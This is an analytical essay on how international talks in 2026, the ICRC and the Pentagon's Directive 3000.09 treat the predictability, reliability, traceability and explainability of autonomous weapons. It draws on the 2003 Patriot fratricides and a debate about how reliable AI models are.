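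A July 2026 draft of the group's final report used the four adjectives again. Paragraph 32 would have banned the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Paragraph 39(c) would have required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the two paragraphs together put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

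At the group's last session, Australia pointed out that the adjectives have separate technical meanings. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions, which the table applies to our drones:

| Term | Proposed meaning, in short | What it would mean for the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The weapon is likely to work correctly | They attack tanks and leave lorries alone |
| Predictable | People can anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions | The commander knows that heavy traffic will mean more wrong targets |
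| Traceable | People can reconstruct its inputs, outputs and behaviour | A log shows which image led to each attack |
| Explainable | People can understand its inputs, outputs and behaviour | An engineer finds that they mistake long pipes on lorries for gun barrels |

A weapon can have one of these properties without the others. Drones that attacked every vehicle they detected would be predictable, but using them among civilians would be illegal.

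Delegates disagreed most about how much predictability to require and whether the text should mention traceability. The United Kingdom said that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing how an AI system reached its output, not to finding the person accountable for it. Pakistan did not see how anyone could ensure accountability without traceability. Both have a point, since a record of the system's process doesn't settle who is to blame, but investigators may never learn enough to decide without one.

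In den Bosch's revised draft of 3 September dropped "explainable" and kept the other three terms. The United States preferred to delete the whole subparagraph but was willing to keep working on the concepts. Israel supported deletion. Türkiye warned that, read literally, the text could require a guarantee that no complex system, "human operator or otherwise", can give, and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" before "predictable". Pakistan replied that it wasn't seeking absolute predictability, and Switzerland asked how states could comply with the law if they couldn't anticipate a weapon's effects.

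Türkiye is right about the guarantee, but under "adequately" each state would judge its own weapons. A fixed percentage wouldn't work either, because the same drones could be acceptable in one valley and illegal in the next. Utrecht University's speaker suggested moving the substance of the four terms into other paragraphs, including the ban in paragraph 32, a duty to test in representative conditions and a new duty to keep operational logs. This seems the most promising approach, because an inspector can more easily check whether a test took place or a log exists than whether a weapon is "adequately predictable".

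The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, In den Bosch summarised it at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. He used none of the four adjectives, but his speech was short and the report may still contain them. Türkiye had already said, in another United Nations transcript, that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

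### Two more years of drafting

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report fell short of the progress states had made but was enough to start negotiating a new treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the existing treaty's 128 parties instead gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Opposition from the United States, Russia and others had prevented a mandate to negotiate a new treaty, although the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

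Russia holds that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons, that the case for new prohibitions is unconvincing, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also expects these weapons to make protecting civilians easier. The United States favours voluntary norms. States that want a treaty, led by a group of seven that includes Austria, Brazil and Mexico, reply that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

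The ICRC wants a treaty with two rules that the July draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The other would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

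The second rule would make effects easier to anticipate without improving the weapon, because a tank will still be a military target an hour later. It wouldn't prevent the drones from mistaking lorries for tanks. Russia and the United States are right that a commander is already required to be able to anticipate an attack's effects. But a treaty could add common limits on targets and standards for testing, so that each state would no longer decide alone how much uncertainty is acceptable.

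### The Pentagon's own rules

The United States has detailed internal rules. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

The directive defines an *unintended engagement* as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Developers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to one. Testing must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for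 further input.

The Pentagon must retest critical safety features after a software change. This requirement resembles the Geneva paragraph on modified weapons that the United States rejected, although that paragraph concerned legal reviews. The directive also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It sets no maximum error rate, so those officials largely decide how much error is acceptable.

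### Two aircraft over Iraq

The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows how a tested weapon can surprise its own crew. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery did not receive the signal that should have identified the jet as friendly. The crew, who had very little time to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

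On 2 April, another battery falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, describes what followed in his book *Army of None* (2018). The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired by itself. The missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

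In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre uses the Patriot accidents to argue that testing can't reveal every way a complex system will fail in war. He therefore asks how much damage a weapon could do before a person regains control. If a weapon fires every ten seconds and takes a minute to shut down, it can make six more mistaken attacks after its crew notices the first.

Nobody could have predicted that a Patriot would hit this Tornado on this flight, but the general risk to friendly aircraft was less surprising. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the identification system had also performed poorly in training exercises. It added that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to kill someone.

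Both batteries had human crews, so human presence was not enough. The first crew had too little time to question the computer, and the second didn't realise what their order would trigger. Directive 3000.09 now requires training and clear procedures for operators. But it exempts some supervised weapons from senior approval if they defend bases against sudden missile attacks, which is one of the Patriot's main uses.

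### A supplier's warning

In February 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most capable AI systems available were "not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. The Pentagon said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it must be free to use the models for all lawful purposes.

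These positions are close, because using a weapon is already unlawful if nobody can anticipate its effects well enough to limit them, so a promise to stay within the law should exclude such a weapon. The disagreement is over whether the company, which knows how the model fails, or the government, which answers for the attack, decides when a system has become reliable enough.

Amodei's warning is hard to test because he gave no error rate and named no task. A model might be reliable enough to intercept missiles over open sea but far too unreliable to identify fighters in a city. Newer models are more capable, but Rabanser and colleagues found that, up to mid-2026, the reliability of software agents had risen much more slowly than their accuracy.

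### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Türkiye's remark about human operators raises a fair objection. Soldiers panic, misread maps and occasionally commit atrocities, yet commanders may lawfully send them into battle. If a drone makes fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, it seems odd to reject it for being unpredictable.

This is a good argument against demanding perfection. It is a less convincing reason to demand nothing, because armies do a lot to make soldiers predictable, including training them, giving them orders and punishing those who break the law. Commanders also know from long experience how people fail. They expect an exhausted soldier to make more mistakes, but may not know that a certain pattern of shadow makes a neural network classify a lorry as a tank.

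Machines that share software can also fail together. Suppose 100 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong target on any given day. On average one of them will do so, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in a million. If 100 drones run the same software, and all of them attack the wrong target in an unusual light that occurs on 1% of days, the average is still one mistake a day. But each day there is a 1% chance of 100 mistakes at once, so a commander who knows only the average would badly underestimate how many mistakes could happen in a day.

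### Surprising the enemy

Armies also want some unpredictability. If a drone always approaches from the north, the enemy will put its guns there. If the drone instead chooses at random among eight approaches, an enemy with one gun will guess correctly one time in eight.

The commander doesn't know which approach the drone will take either, but can check beforehand that all eight avoid villages and lead to the same target. The enemy then can't predict the drone's approach, but the commander can still anticipate every legally relevant effect. If the drone chose its target at random, the commander could anticipate those effects only by also checking every target on the list.

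The enemy can also make a weapon less predictable to its own commander by jamming its signals or setting up decoys. An enemy who discovers that the drones look for gun barrels might fix long pipes to civilian lorries. If the drones then mistook 20% of lorries for tanks instead of 2%, they would attack an average of two lorries in the quieter valley, instead of the 0.2 the commander had forecast. The commander might not discover the error until the drones had hit a lorry.
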